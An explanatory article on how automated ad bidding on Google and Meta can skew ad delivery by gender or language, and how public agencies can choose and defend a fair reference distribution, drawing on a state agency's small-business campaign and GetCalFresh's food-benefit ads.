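# Automated ad bidding and equitable public outreach: setting and defending a fair delivery target

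## How automated advertising works and what a public agency wants from it

In automated ad bidding, an online advertising platform decides, on the advertiser's behalf, how much to bid each time there is a chance to show an ad. The advertiser sets a budget and picks a bidding objective, which is the result the platform tries to get as much of as possible within that budget. This is usually clicks on the ad or a later action such as a sign-up. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both sell advertising this way. Public agencies use the same systems as shops do to tell people about grants and benefits.

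A shop can usually accept whatever mix of customers the bidding brings in, but an agency often cannot, because it may want women and men, or speakers of different languages, to hear about its programme in proportions it considers fair. The usual bidding objectives do not account for those proportions, because a click counts the same whoever makes it.

### A state agency's campaign for small businesses

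Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with an unnamed US state agency in this position. The agency was advertising a government website with information about taxes, support services and grants for people who ran a business or planned to start one. Women had long been under-represented among the state's business owners, as they are nationally. The Census Bureau reported in 2023 that women owned 39% of the country's 36.4 million businesses. The agency did not want its advertising to make this worse, so it wanted the ads to reach Google users in proportion to the state's population, which it took to be half male and half female. It set no target for who went on to found a business or win a grant.

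Like many agencies with small budgets, this one hired an outside marketing vendor to run its ads. The campaigns ran on several platforms, but the researchers studied Google Search, where the agency had spent the most in the previous year. Each ad there had a headline and a short description of the website. The keywords, the search terms that make an ad eligible to appear, came from a list of business terms, often paired with the state's name. The vendor restricted the ads to the state. It ran two campaigns with an average budget of $65 a day each. They differed only in their bidding objective, which was clicks for one and conversions, the actions after a click that the advertiser counts as success, for the other. The vendor also set an average target cost of $2.50 per conversion, at which $65 would have bought 26 conversions.

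### From a search to a conversion

Google's *The ad auction* describes what happens when someone in the state types a phrase close to one of those keywords. Google first gathers every ad whose keywords match the search closely enough and discards those that cannot run, such as ads meant for another country. It then gives each remaining ad a score, called Ad Rank, drops the ads that fall below a minimum, and places the rest on the page in order of score. The process repeats for every search, so two people who type the same words a few minutes apart may see different ads.

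The bid is only one part of the score. Google lists six factors that decide which ads appear and in what order:

- the bid, which is the most the advertiser will pay for a click
- the quality of the ad and of the page it leads to
- the expected effect of additions such as a phone number
- the minimum score for the position
- the context of the search
- how close the competing ads are to one another

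Context includes the search terms, the person's location and device, the time, the other results on the page, and "other user signals and attributes", which Google does not define. An ad with a lower bid can beat one with a higher bid if Google rates it as more useful, and advertisers often pay less than their maximum bid.

An impression is one appearance of the agency's ad. Reach is the number of different people who see the ad, which can be lower than the number of impressions because one person may see it several times. On Google Search, the agency pays only when someone clicks. Advertisers still like to compare campaigns by cost per thousand impressions (CPM), which they calculate afterwards by dividing the amount spent by the number of impressions and multiplying by 1,000. If 1,000 impressions bring in 40 clicks at $1.50 each, the CPM is $60. CPM rises if clicks become more expensive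 or if people click more often.

Advertisers define what counts as a conversion, and their definitions vary a good deal. The state agency counted a second click, on particular links within its website, as evidence that the visitor was making real use of the material. This measure separates people who looked around from people who left at once, but it cannot show whether anyone got help with a business.

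### What the advertiser can ask for

Google's name for a bidding objective, together with any limit on cost, is a bid strategy. Three of them matter most here.

Google's "Maximise clicks" bidding aims to get "as many clicks as possible within your budget" (*About Maximize clicks bidding*). The advertiser chooses an average daily budget and Google sets the bids. The advertiser can cap the bids, but Google warns in *Maximize clicks* that a cap may reduce the number of clicks.

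"Maximise conversions" has the same form, with conversions in place of clicks. The advertiser has to set up conversion tracking first so that Google can tell which clicks led to the desired action. According to Google's *About Maximize conversions bidding*, Google tries to spend the full daily budget, so a campaign that used to underspend may suddenly cost much more. Google also ignores the advertiser's existing bid adjustments, which are standing instructions to bid higher or lower depending on where, when and how people search, except those that exclude a type of device.

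The third strategy is target cost per action, or target CPA. The advertiser sets the average price it will pay for a conversion, and Google seeks as many conversions as it can at that average, with some costing more and some less. Google prioritises meeting the target over spending the whole budget. Since June 2026 Google has been relabelling "Maximise conversions with a target CPA" as "Target CPA", without changing how the bidding works. The state agency's conversion campaign ran in 2024 under the older label with a target set, and would probably be labelled "Target CPA" today.

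Google markets the two conversion strategies as part of Smart Bidding. According to Google's *About automated bidding*, Google sets a new bid for every search based on how likely the ad is to produce the result the advertiser wants. It uses signals such as device, location, time of day, language, operating system and whether the person is on a remarketing list, which typically holds people who have dealt with the advertiser before. The system also learns from the results of its earlier bids. An agency that chooses "Maximise conversions" is therefore asking Google to look for people who resemble those who have already converted.

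Google's help pages name the ingredients of Ad Rank but not the weights. Meta has been more explicit about its own auction, which takes place when someone scrolling through one of its apps is about to reach a space for an ad. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) gives the calculation in words, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, write it out as a formula:

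Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The ad with the highest total value wins the space. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, and the quality score reflects factors such as how often people hide the ad.

Suppose an agency bids $20 for a sign-up. Meta estimates a 2% chance that one user will sign up and a 1% chance for another, and the quality score adds 0.05 in both cases. The formula then values the ad at 0.45 for the first user and 0.25 for the second. If a rival ad is worth 0.30 for each of them, the agency wins the first user and loses the second, although it bid the same amount for both. Imana and colleagues point out that under Meta's usual automatic bidding, the company's software sets the bid as well as the other two terms, and reports none of them to the advertiser.

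It is uncertain how far the formula applies to Google Search. Google and Meta both combine a bid with predictions about the user and a judgement of the ad, but only Meta has said how it combines them.

### Targeting and delivery

The agency was willing to reach both users in that example. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see the ad, for example by place, age range or keywords. Delivery is the platform's selection of who actually sees the ad from among the people the advertiser allowed. The state agency targeted by place and search term but not by gender, so its targeting was neutral on its face between women and men. Who then saw the ads depended on who searched for those terms and on what happened in each auction.

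Neutral targeting does not guarantee even delivery. According to Corpus and Koenecke's summary, Latanya Sweeney found in 2013 that Google's AdSense was more likely to deliver ads for arrest records for Black names than for white ones, and Ali and colleagues (2019) found that Facebook delivered bodybuilding ads to an audience that was over 80% male. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that science and technology job ads meant to be gender-neutral went disproportionately to men because women were more expensive to reach.

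Meta acknowledged in *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad, even where the advertiser cannot target by gender, age or zip code.

### The ads for GetCalFresh

The second case is GetCalFresh, an online service that made it easier to apply for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food benefits programme SNAP, once known as food stamps. Code for America, a non-profit rather than a government agency, built and ran the service. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) studied GetCalFresh's Google Search ads in San Diego County, where the service spent roughly $400 a day on people searching for phrases such as "how to apply for food stamps". A conversion here was a submitted application, a far more demanding standard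 than the state agency's second click.

GetCalFresh wanted its enrollees to include a "fair" share of Spanish speakers but did not specify a number. The service worked in English and Spanish, but Spanish speakers often faced confusing instructions that defaulted to English, and there was uncertainty and fear about how using the benefit might affect eligible residents who were not US citizens. To set a benchmark, the researchers used San Diego residents living below the poverty line as a rough stand-in for those eligible. Of these nearly half a million people, 23% mainly spoke Spanish. Under Google's default budget allocation, Spanish speakers accounted for about 7% of conversions.

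GetCalFresh still exists, but it can no longer receive the submitted applications that the study counted as conversions. According to *GetCalFresh sunset* (2025), a notice from the legal-aid group Legal Services of Northern California, the state decided to retire the application tool because its own site, BenefitsCal, was now fully working. GetCalFresh was to stop passing on applications after 30 September 2025, but the site would stay up, with digital ads to educate people about CalFresh. GetCalFresh's *What’s different if you’ve been here before* confirms that the service now directs applicants to BenefitsCal, and Code for America's *About GetCalFresh* describes what remains as a source of information and live help.

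The state agency cared about who saw its ads, while GetCalFresh cared about who applied. The agency had to rely on Google's guesses at whether each user was male or female, and some users had no label. GetCalFresh knew each applicant's preferred language because the form required them to choose one. The studies share an author, Allison Koenecke of Cornell University, and Eric Giannella, who co-wrote the earlier one, was at Code for America, so the evidence does not come from two unconnected groups of researchers.

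Neither study found any sign of a malfunction. Google was pursuing the objectives it had been given. Even so, the state agency's click campaign went disproportionately to users labelled male, and the Spanish-speaking share of GetCalFresh's conversions was less than a third of the benchmark. When a bidding system works as intended but the outcome differs from what the agency expected, the agency could pay to change the outcome or conclude that its expectation was wrong. Either way, it has to be able to say which group shares it is comparing the results with and why it chose them.

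## How a bidding objective pulls delivery away from parity

An automated bidding system spends the budget where it expects the most clicks or conversions per dollar. If it expects those to cost less from one group than from another, the first group will see the ad more often, even if the system has no instructions about groups. Corpus and Koenecke cite three causes from earlier research: the platform's predictions about who will find an ad relevant, competition from other advertisers, and real differences in how often groups click or convert. These causes can add up or cancel out, and the final group shares do not show which ones contributed.

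### Predicted relevance

A platform has to predict who will respond to an ad before anyone has seen it. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect of these predictions on Facebook with two ads, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, that had the same budget and were open to all adults in the United States. On average, the audience was more than 75% male for the bodybuilding ad and more than 90% female for the cosmetics ad. When the researchers cut each ad down to a bare link, the audience was 48% male for bodybuilding and 40% male for cosmetics. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture brought the large gap back.

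The gap appeared at the start of each run, before users had much chance to react. About six and a half hours in, the researchers swapped the two pictures, and within an hour the gender proportions had reversed. Men's and women's click rates did not change significantly at the swap, so user behaviour does not explain the reversal. The researchers also made some pictures 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but software could still read the image. Ads with stereotypically masculine pictures still reached a larger share of men than ads with feminine ones (43% against 39% in one audience, 58% against 44% in another). This strongly suggests that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically and using the result to choose who saw the ads.

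Such a prediction may be accurate, or it may rest on a stereotype that is wrong for that ad. The experiments were run in 2019 on a platform where people scroll past pictures. The state agency's Google ads contained only text, and everyone who saw them had typed a search about business, which probably reduced the guesswork. Google still scores each ad on how useful it expects the ad to be, so predictions could matter there too.

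### Competition

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, uses an example with two advertisers to explain the effect of competition. One wants to reach both men and women, and the other wants to reach only women. Auctions for women have an extra bidder, which raises the price of winning. If the first advertiser bids the same amount for everyone, it loses more of the auctions for women and shows its ad mainly to men.

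Ali and colleagues tested this by running the same ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. When the ad was open to all US users, the correlation between budget and male share was −0.88. A small budget is spent on the cheaper auctions, while a larger one can also cover more expensive ones. Public agencies often have small budgets, so they may be especially exposed to this effect.

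The idea for the test came from Lambrecht and Tucker's science and technology job ads, which men saw more often even though women clicked on them at a higher rate. According to Ali and colleagues, the suggested explanation is that women's readiness to click made them more expensive to advertise to. A group's high response rate can therefore lead to the group seeing an ad less often, if other advertisers have also noticed that rate.

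Which group costs more also depends on what the advertiser counts. In *Efficient Online Recruitment of Patients With Depressive Symptoms Using Social Media*, researchers spent equal amounts on Facebook ads to men and to women. Each tracked lead, meaning a potential participant, cost €9.17 among women and €17.87 among men. Each enrolled participant cost €26.48 among women and €55.53 among men. An advertiser might pay more to show an ad to a woman than to a man, but less for each woman who signs up than for each man.

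### Different rates of clicking and converting

Perfect predictions and equal prices would still not guarantee parity. Baumann and three co-authors show this in a simulation that treats each ad slot as a yes-or-no decision. The platform earns an amount α if it shows the ad and the user clicks. If it shows something else, it earns β. With p as the user's chance of clicking, the platform does best by showing the ad whenever

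p > β / α

The simulation can vary one cause while holding the other fixed. In one set of runs, α was 1 and β was 0.03 for everyone, so the cut-off was a 3% chance of a click. Men's average chance of clicking was 4.8%, but most were almost certain not to click and a few were very likely to. Under that distribution, about 16% of men clear the cut-off. If women are half as likely to click on average, about 8% of them clear it, and the audience is roughly two-thirds male even though the rule is the same for everyone and every prediction is correct.

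In another set of runs, men and women had identical click rates, but women were more valuable to other advertisers, which raises β for women. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.03, the cut-off for men is 15%, and doubling β for women raises theirs to 30%. About 9% of men and 6% of women then see the ad, so the audience is about 61% male. An advertiser looking only at the gender shares would have trouble telling this case from the one in which women clicked less.

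### A small model of value and price

Value and price can be combined in a simple model of a whole campaign. It is an illustration, not a description of how Google or Meta sets bids. For each group g:

- x_g is the number of impressions the group receives
- v_g is what each impression is worth to the bidding objective, such as the expected number of clicks
- c_g is how quickly the price climbs, so that the next impression costs c_g × x_g

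The price rises because the system buys the cheapest impressions first. Buying x_g impressions costs ½ × c_g × x_g² in total. The system maximizes total value, the sum of v_g × x_g, within the budget.

At the best split, the last dollar buys the same value in every group. If it did not, the system could move a dollar from one group to another and come out ahead. The last impression in group g brings in v_g at a price of c_g × x_g, so the ratio v_g / (c_g × x_g) has to be equal across groups. It follows that

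x_g is proportional to v_g / c_g

Suppose c is the same for men and women, and that men click on 6.1% of impressions and women on 5%. The ratio of the click rates is 1.22, so men receive 1.22 / 2.22 of the impressions, or 55%. If the advertiser switches the objective to conversions without changing the ad or the audience, and women convert 1.22 times as often as men, the split reverses to 45% male and 55% female.

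Price differences can widen the delivery gap or close it. If men click 1.22 times as often as women, and the price of reaching women climbs 1.22 times as fast as the price of reaching men, men get 60% of impressions. If women click 1.22 times as often instead, the higher price exactly offsets their higher click rate and delivery is even. The bidding objective doesn't include parity, so a small change in either ratio would make delivery uneven again.

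In this model, c_g reflects both scarcity and competition from other bidders. If fewer women search for the chosen keywords, the system uses up the cheap auctions for women sooner and the cost of reaching them rises faster, even if no other advertiser is bidding for them.

The model wrongly implies that a bigger budget buys more impressions in the same proportions. Ali and colleagues found that the proportions changed with the budget. A higher minimum price for women would explain why the smallest budgets went mostly to men. The model also assumes that a group's click rate does not affect what its impressions cost, which is doubtful on Google Search because the advertiser pays by the click. If every click cost the same, a group that clicked 22% more would also cost 22% more per impression, so favouring it would not buy more clicks for the same budget.

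### The state agency's original campaigns

The state agency's two campaigns ran for 31 weeks between April and November 2024 and differed only in their bidding objective, so comparing them is close to a direct test of the objective's effect. The figures below are the male share of impressions among users whom Google labelled male or female.

In the campaign that maximised clicks, the male share was 0.550, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.554. Delivery leaned towards men consistently over the 31 weeks, and men clicked at a higher rate than women. In the campaign that maximised conversions, the male share was 0.486, with an interval of 0.480 to 0.491, and women converted at a slightly higher rate per impression. In both campaigns, the group with the higher rate of the action being maximised received more of the ads, as the model predicts.

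Corpus and Koenecke report that the conversion campaign's weekly male share fluctuated without a consistent skew in either direction, and they do not think the campaign shows Google favouring women. But they count delivery as even when the 99% interval includes 0.5, and the interval for the whole campaign does not. Both descriptions can be right, since larger weekly swings could easily hide a lean of 1.4 percentage points. It seems safest to treat the click campaign as clearly skewed and the conversion campaign as close to even, with a slight lean towards women.

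The spending figures are a further check on the model. If click rates alone had produced the 55/45 split, men's click rate would have been 1.22 times women's, and men would have accounted for about 60% of the spending, because they would have received more impressions at a higher price each. Their actual share was 56.3%, with an interval of 55.0% to 57.6%. Impressions shown to men therefore cost about 5% more than those shown to women, or about 11% more at the top of the interval.

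In the model, spending per impression is proportional to the click rate, so a 5% difference in spending implies a 5% difference in click rates. The rest of the gap would then come from women's prices climbing about 16% faster than men's. This estimate relies on a rough model, and click rates by gender would be better evidence. Still, it suggests that Corpus and Koenecke's hypothesis, that men were more likely to click, may explain only part of the gap. Women's impressions also cost more than men's when the agency later ran campaigns aimed at one gender at a time, which is consistent with competition or scarcity having contributed.

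Corpus and Koenecke say they cannot isolate the reasons for the skew, because Google hides its auction from advertisers. They could see who received the ads but not which auctions the agency had lost or what Google had predicted about each user. More men than women may have been searching for business terms in the first place. The analytics firm SimilarWeb estimates that 58% of Google's users are male, while a survey in Switzerland found no significant difference between men and women. Neither source covers people looking for business help in this state.

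The difference between the two campaigns is more informative than either result alone. They used the same keywords in the same state, so a surplus of men among the searchers should have affected both, yet their male shares differed by 6.4 percentage points. The bidding objective is the obvious explanation, but not quite the only one. The vendor did not assign searches to the campaigns at random, and the target of $2.50 per conversion would have restrained only the campaign bidding for conversions. The comparison also covers only one agency and one pair of campaigns.

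### Evidence from Facebook

A Facebook experiment gives similar evidence. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) ran pairs of job ads under a conversions objective and a reach objective. Under the reach objective, Facebook tries to show the ad to as many people as possible, whether or not they respond.

In all three job categories, the gender gap between the paired ads was smaller under the reach objective than under the conversion objective. For both delivery drivers and sales associates, the skew was statistically significant in all three repeats under conversion and in two of the three under reach. The conversion results came from earlier runs, so changes in the market between the two sets of runs may account for some of the difference.

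Choosing the reach objective reduced the skew but did not remove it. In the model, reach values every new person equally, so v_g no longer favours the group that responds more, but c_g can still differ. Facebook's relevance predictions also still affect delivery. Ali and colleagues used the reach objective for their near-invisible pictures and still found a gender difference. One of the state agency's campaigns rewarded clicks and the other conversions, so neither shows how Google would have delivered the ads under an objective like reach.

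Corpus and Koenecke see no theoretical basis for predicting which group will click or convert more in a given campaign. They advise advertisers to try different bidding strategies and record the skew under each. For an agency that already runs two campaigns, as this one did, the main extra work is keeping the records.

### Price caps

Advertisers often limit what they will pay to protect a small budget. This can add to the skew because it rules out the most expensive auctions, which may not be spread evenly across groups.

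Suppose a click from a man costs between $1.50 and $2.50, with every price in that range equally common, and a click from a woman costs between $1.75 and $2.75, also evenly spread. An advertiser willing to pay $3.00 can win all of these clicks. With a cap of $2.00, it can win half of the clicks from men and a quarter of the clicks from women. If equal numbers are available from each group, two-thirds of the clicks it wins will come from men, although clicks from women cost only 25 cents more on average.

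Corpus and Koenecke give the same warning about a low maximum cost per action. The state agency's $2.50 was a target for the average, which is less strict than a maximum but can still be set too low. Google's advice for non-profits, *Understanding budgets and bidding*, gives a very low target CPA as one reason a campaign may not spend its whole budget. An agency whose campaign is underspending and skewed should try raising the target before looking for subtler causes. For GetCalFresh, Spanish speakers were the more expensive group to enrol, so a tight target would probably have reduced their share first.

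Google's Ad Grants programme gives non-profits up to $329 a day in free search advertising, with a limit of $2.00 per click. Corpus and Koenecke want Google to remove the limit because it could keep non-profits from advertising to groups that cost more to reach.

The limit is narrower than their criticism implies. According to Google's *Programme overview*, it covers manual bidding and some automated strategies, but Maximise conversions, Target CPA and Target ROAS (which aims for a set return on ad spending) can bid above $2.00. Google's *Account management policy* also requires accounts created since 22 April 2019 to use conversion-based bidding, unless they use Smart campaigns, a simplified campaign type.

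The limit therefore mostly affects older accounts and those just starting out. Google lets a non-profit with no conversion data begin with Maximise clicks, and suggests moving to conversion bidding after roughly 15 to 30 conversions in 30 days. Google says in *Expectations of the program* that the limit stops non-profits from driving up auction prices, so that each grant buys more clicks.

Bidding for conversions gets a non-profit past the limit, but it also ties delivery to whichever group converts most cheaply. Two other grant rules could have a similar effect. Grant ads appear below those of paying advertisers, so a group that paying advertisers compete for may be harder to reach whatever the non-profit bids. Accounts must also keep an overall click rate of 5% a month, and Google tells those that fall short to pause keywords with low click rates. If an under-served group uses those keywords,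 its share will fall further. None of this explains the state agency's results, because it paid for its ads.

### Telling the causes apart

An agency can partly diagnose the problem using its own campaign reports. Google Ads let Corpus and Koenecke break down impressions, clicks, conversions and spending by inferred gender. That is enough to calculate each group's click rate, conversion rate and cost.

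| What the reports show | Most likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The over-served group clicks or converts more often per impression | Different response rates | Run the same ads under another bidding objective |
| The under-served group costs more per click or per conversion | Competition or scarcity | Raise the budget or loosen the price cap |
| Response rates and costs are similar, but the skew appears within hours of launch | Predicted relevance | Change the wording or picture and nothing else |

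Group shares are enough to compare response rates. If men account for 55% of impressions and 60% of clicks, the ratio of men's click rate to women's is (60/40) divided by (55/45), or about 1.23. *Leveraging Social Media to Achieve Population-Level Reach of Lung Cancer Screening-Eligible Individuals* similarly compared the age and sex breakdown of clicks with that of impressions for five Facebook campaigns with 3.1 million impressions and 24,816 clicks. The researchers used a chi-square test to check whether the differences were larger than chance would readily produce.

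Those campaigns showed the ads about three times to each person they reached. Repetition can distort the comparison, because a group that sees the same ad many times may have a low click rate per impression even if many of its members click once.

A group's cost per thousand impressions (CPM) can be high just because its members click often, so cost per click is a better sign of competition for that group.

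Even so, similar averages do not rule out any of the causes. In Baumann's simulation, the platform shows the ad only to people whose chance of clicking is above the cut-off. When women were half as likely as men to click overall, click rates among people who saw the ad would have been about 29% for men and 28% for women. An agency that saw only those figures might conclude that men and women were equally interested, even though the platform had screened out far more of the women.

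The same thing can happen with prices. A system that maximises clicks keeps buying from the cheaper group until the next click there costs as much as one from the more expensive group. In the v/c model, this leaves both groups with the same average cost per click, even when their c_g values are very different. A large difference in response or cost is good evidence of a cause, but finding no difference is only weak evidence against one.

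For this reason, the checks in the right-hand column of the table are more useful than the averages. They work best if the agency changes one setting at a time and runs the old and new versions side by side. Ali and colleagues ran the ads they compared at the same time, so each faced the same users and rival advertisers. They also gave many of the ads separate random audiences to keep them from bidding against each other.

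An advertiser on Google Search cannot sort unknown searchers into random audiences as easily, but it can alternate two versions across days and times of day. Corpus and Koenecke also warn that a new campaign's figures are unstable during its learning period. An agency should leave out those first days when it compares response rates or costs, but should look at them if it suspects that predicted relevance is skewing delivery.

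## Choosing the reference distribution

The state agency's click campaign, at 55% male, counts as skewed only because the agency chose a 50/50 split as its reference distribution, the set of group shares against which an agency judges delivery. Other reasonable references have a male share as high as 58%, and one that the agency could easily have chosen by mistake has a male share of 72%.

### Which groups to compare

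An agency can seldom test delivery for every trait. Corpus and Koenecke advise it to start with the groups historically shut out of the advertised opportunity, then check what data it can get. In their state, both women and racial minorities were under-represented among business owners, but the agency focused on gender. Race would have been much harder to study because it is not among the demographic traits that Corpus and Koenecke list for Google Search, which are age, language, gender and household income.

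An agency can look for data on the missing trait elsewhere, but each source has drawbacks. It can buy data from brokers, but Corpus and Koenecke cite research in which brokers' labels were less accurate than a coin flip, and they warn that a government that buys personal data may lose local trust. It could estimate race from surnames and home addresses, but a search advertiser has neither. An agency that runs an application form can ask about almost any trait there, but it gets answers only from people who reach the form.

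GetCalFresh had both such a form and evidence of a shortfall. Koenecke and colleagues found that in every California county, Spanish speakers made up a smaller share of GetCalFresh's applicants than of residents in poverty. The form was also available in Chinese, but the study excluded people who used that version because there were so few of them.

A target for a broad group can hide poor delivery to a narrower group within it. AEO, a US non-profit that supports very small businesses, reports in its *Women Business Ownership Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) that women of colour are 47% of women entrepreneurs and 57% of women taking steps to start a business. A campaign could reach women and men equally but reach few women of colour, and so miss most of the women who are about to need the website. If the agency wants to avoid this, it needs a separate reference for women of colour and data on who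 they are.

### Resident population

The simplest reference is each group's share of the people who live in the area. If N_g is the number of residents in group g, then

reference share of g = N_g / (sum of N over all groups)

The state agency used this reference, which takes its numbers from the census. An agency should normally count only adults in the area where the ads run. Most of the other references use the same formula but count a different group of people in N.

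### Eligible population

Here N_g is the number of people in group g who qualify for the programme. Agencies rarely have that count, so they use a stand-in. Koenecke and colleagues used San Diego residents in poverty, 23% of whom mainly spoke Spanish. They call poverty a good proxy for eligibility, but the programme also has other rules, including some on immigration status that are unlikely to exclude Spanish and English speakers at the same rate.

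A service that helps people apply may also want to leave out those who already have the benefit. Suppose 100,000 people qualify, 23,000 of them Spanish speakers, and that 60% of the Spanish speakers and 80% of everyone else are already enrolled. That leaves 9,200 Spanish speakers and 15,400 others, so the Spanish-speaking share of the reference rises from 23% to 37%. The enrolment rates are invented, but any group with a lower take-up rate than everyone else makes up a larger share of the people still to be reached than of those eligible.

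No census table counts business owners together with people planning to start a business, the two groups the state agency's website was for. AEO puts women at 45% of US entrepreneurs. For people starting out, the National Women's Business Council (NWBC), which advises the federal government, quotes a Senate committee's finding that women create "about half of new businesses" (*By The Numbers*, edition covering 2023). The website's eligible population includes both groups, so a male share between 50% and 55% seems a fair guess. The figures for women are national, and the state's could differ.

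### The platform's eligible audience

A platform can only show ads to its users, so another possible reference is each group's share of the users the ad could have reached. Meta adopted this reference in its 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing ads. Meta engineers Fettes, Cheung and colleagues (2023) accept that many definitions of fairness could apply to personalised ads. Their definition compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience, and Meta's software adjusts bids to bring the two closer together.

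Imana and colleagues set out the definition. The eligible audience, E, is every user who fits the advertiser's targeting and has received at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. For each user u, I_u is the number of ad impressions that user received in those 30 days from all advertisers. The reference for group g, which Meta calls the eligible ratio, is

eligible ratio of g = (sum of I_u over users in E who belong to g) / (sum of I_u over all users in E)

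The formula is based on impressions, so heavy users count for more than light ones. If an eligible audience has 50 women who each received 20 impressions and 50 men who each received 30, the women received 1,000 impressions and the men 1,500. The eligible ratio for women is then 1,000 / 2,500, or 40%. An ad that delivered half of its impressions to women would count as skewed towards them, even though women are half of the audience.

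That weighting is easy to miss in official descriptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes comparing the users eligible to see an ad with those who actually see it, which sounds like a count of people. The weighted and unweighted versions agree only if every group receives the same average number of ads per person. A group that spends less time on Meta's apps gets a lower reference, and someone who saw no ads in the past month is left out.

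The advertiser's targeting also changes this reference. If an agency uploads a client list that is 70% male and restricts the ad to it, the reference will be close to 70% male, and delivery at that level will pass. The match will not be exact because Meta will not find an account for everyone on the list. Imana and colleagues uploaded lists drawn from North Carolina voter records with equal numbers of men and women, and of Black and white voters. They estimated that the eligible audience was 45% male and 55% female, and 42% Black and 58% white. Differences in how often Meta matched each group to an account could explain the imbalance.

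They had to estimate the ratios because Meta does not give advertisers the data to calculate them. They averaged the actual delivery shares of all the ads they had run with Meta's correction switched on. This is reasonable if the correction works, but it assumes that delivery was close to the reference, so an agency could not use it to check whether Meta had got the delivery right.

For Google Search, the closest thing the state agency had to a reference distribution was SimilarWeb's estimate that 58% of Google's users are male. Corpus and Koenecke used this estimate only to simulate the gender of users whom Google had not labelled, not as a standard of fairness. It is a crude reference for the campaign because it dates from November 2025, a year after the campaign ended, and covers all of Google's users instead of people in one state who searched for particular business terms.

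### People who search for the service

Those searchers are a possible reference in their own right. If r_g is the fraction of group g that searches for the service in a given period, then

reference share of g = N_g × r_g / (sum of N × r over all groups)

If there are equal numbers of men and women, and 6% of men and 4% of women look for business help online, the reference distribution is 60% male. The size of each group (N) comes from the census, but the share looking for help (r) is difficult to find. An agency could ask residents in a survey whether they had searched for this kind of help in the past year.

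An agency should not use its own campaign reports to estimate who is searching. Those reports cover only the people to whom Google showed the ad, so they already include any skew in delivery. If the agency used them as the reference, it would find no skew, because it would be comparing the delivery figures with themselves.

The advertiser's keywords also determine who counts as a searcher. GetCalFresh's Spanish campaign used translated phrases such as "solicitar cupones de alimentos", and Google showed those ads only to people who had also set Google to Spanish. A list of only English phrases would have produced a reference with far fewer Spanish speakers. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that fewer Spanish speakers were searching for these terms, but they had no internal Google data to confirm it. Low interest may result from past exclusion, as Meta acknowledges with the example of women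 who show less interest in physics careers because they have few role models in the field.

### Current users or owners

An agency can also compare delivery with the makeup of the group that already uses the service or holds the asset. For the state agency, this group is business owners. Women owned 39% of US businesses in 2023, but it does not follow that men owned the other 61%.

NWBC's *By the Numbers* puts women's share of businesses at 39.2% and men's at 54.9%, which leaves about 6% in neither group. The U.S. Census Bureau counts a business as belonging to women or to men only if they hold at least 51% of it, according to its *Male-owned employer firms, Reference year 2023*. Businesses that men and women own equally go into a separate category. Some companies, such as those with publicly traded shares, have no owner whose sex could be recorded.

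The state agency measured delivery only among users labelled male or female, so the matching reference leaves out that 6%. The male share is then 54.9 / (54.9 + 39.2), or 58.3%. Splitting the 6% evenly between men and women instead gives 57.9%. Either way, the correct figure is about 3 points below the 61% obtained by subtracting the female share, 39.2%, from 100%.

The answer also depends on which businesses the agency counts. Figures from NWBC separate firms that have employees from those that do not:

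| Type of firm | Women-owned | Male-owned | Other | Male share, leaving out "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With employees | 22.9% | 59.8% | 17.2% | 72.3% |
| Without employees | 42.5% | 54.0% | 3.5% | 56.0% |

About 84% of US businesses have no employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Data About Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2025), and a website for people starting a business probably serves mostly owners of businesses like these. An agency that based its target on the figures for employers would be aiming at a much more male group than its real audience.

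Counting people instead of firms changes the result again. AEO reports that women are 45% of entrepreneurs, which implies that men are about 55%. Part of the gap between 45% and 39% probably comes from jointly owned businesses. A woman who owns half of a firm with her husband is an entrepreneur, but the firm does not count as women-owned. A count of people is the better match because ads reach people.

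For GetCalFresh, the equivalent reference would have been its existing applicants. Spanish speakers were already under-represented among them in every county, so this reference would have built that shortfall into the target.

### A share set to close a gap

An agency may want the under-represented group to receive more than its share of the population, so that the existing gap closes faster. The required share follows from the size of the gap and the speed of change. Suppose there are S businesses and women own a share w of them. If n new ones open and none close, the share of the new businesses that women must own to bring their overall share up to a target T is

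x = T + (T − w) × S / n

If 20,000 new businesses are added to an existing 100,000, of which women own 42%, women must own 60% of the new businesses to meet an overall target of 45%, and 90% of them to meet a target of 50%. If women own half of the new businesses, their overall share rises only to 43.3%.

The x in this formula is a share of new businesses, and converting it to a share of impressions requires another assumption. Women would need to receive 60% of the impressions if those who saw the ad were as likely as men to start a business, and 75% if they were half as likely. Advertising also accounts for only some new businesses, so the agency would have to decide how much of the gap its ads should be expected to close.

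The formula also gives a minimum. The state agency said it wanted to avoid widening the ownership gap, and in this example any women's share of new businesses above 42% would achieve that, so its 50/50 reference was more ambitious than necessary. The original click campaign, with 45% of impressions going to women, might already have met this aim if the state resembles the country and the women who saw the ads were as likely as the men to start a business.

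### A share chosen by public consultation

An agency can ask people what the reference distribution should be instead of deriving it from a count. Koenecke and colleagues did this for GetCalFresh by surveying Americans about several possible splits between English and Spanish speakers. To get a number from such a survey, the agency has to decide whom to ask, which options to offer and how to combine the answers.

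The rule for combining residents' answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. Suppose 35% of residents want Spanish speakers to make up 10% of enrolments, 25% want 23%, and 40% want 30%. The most popular choice is 30%, but the median resident wants 23%. An agency that picks the rule after seeing the answers is in effect picking the reference distribution.

Consultation does not remove the need for population data. Before choosing, respondents in the GetCalFresh survey learned that Spanish speakers were 23% of San Diego residents in poverty, and that figure may well have influenced them.

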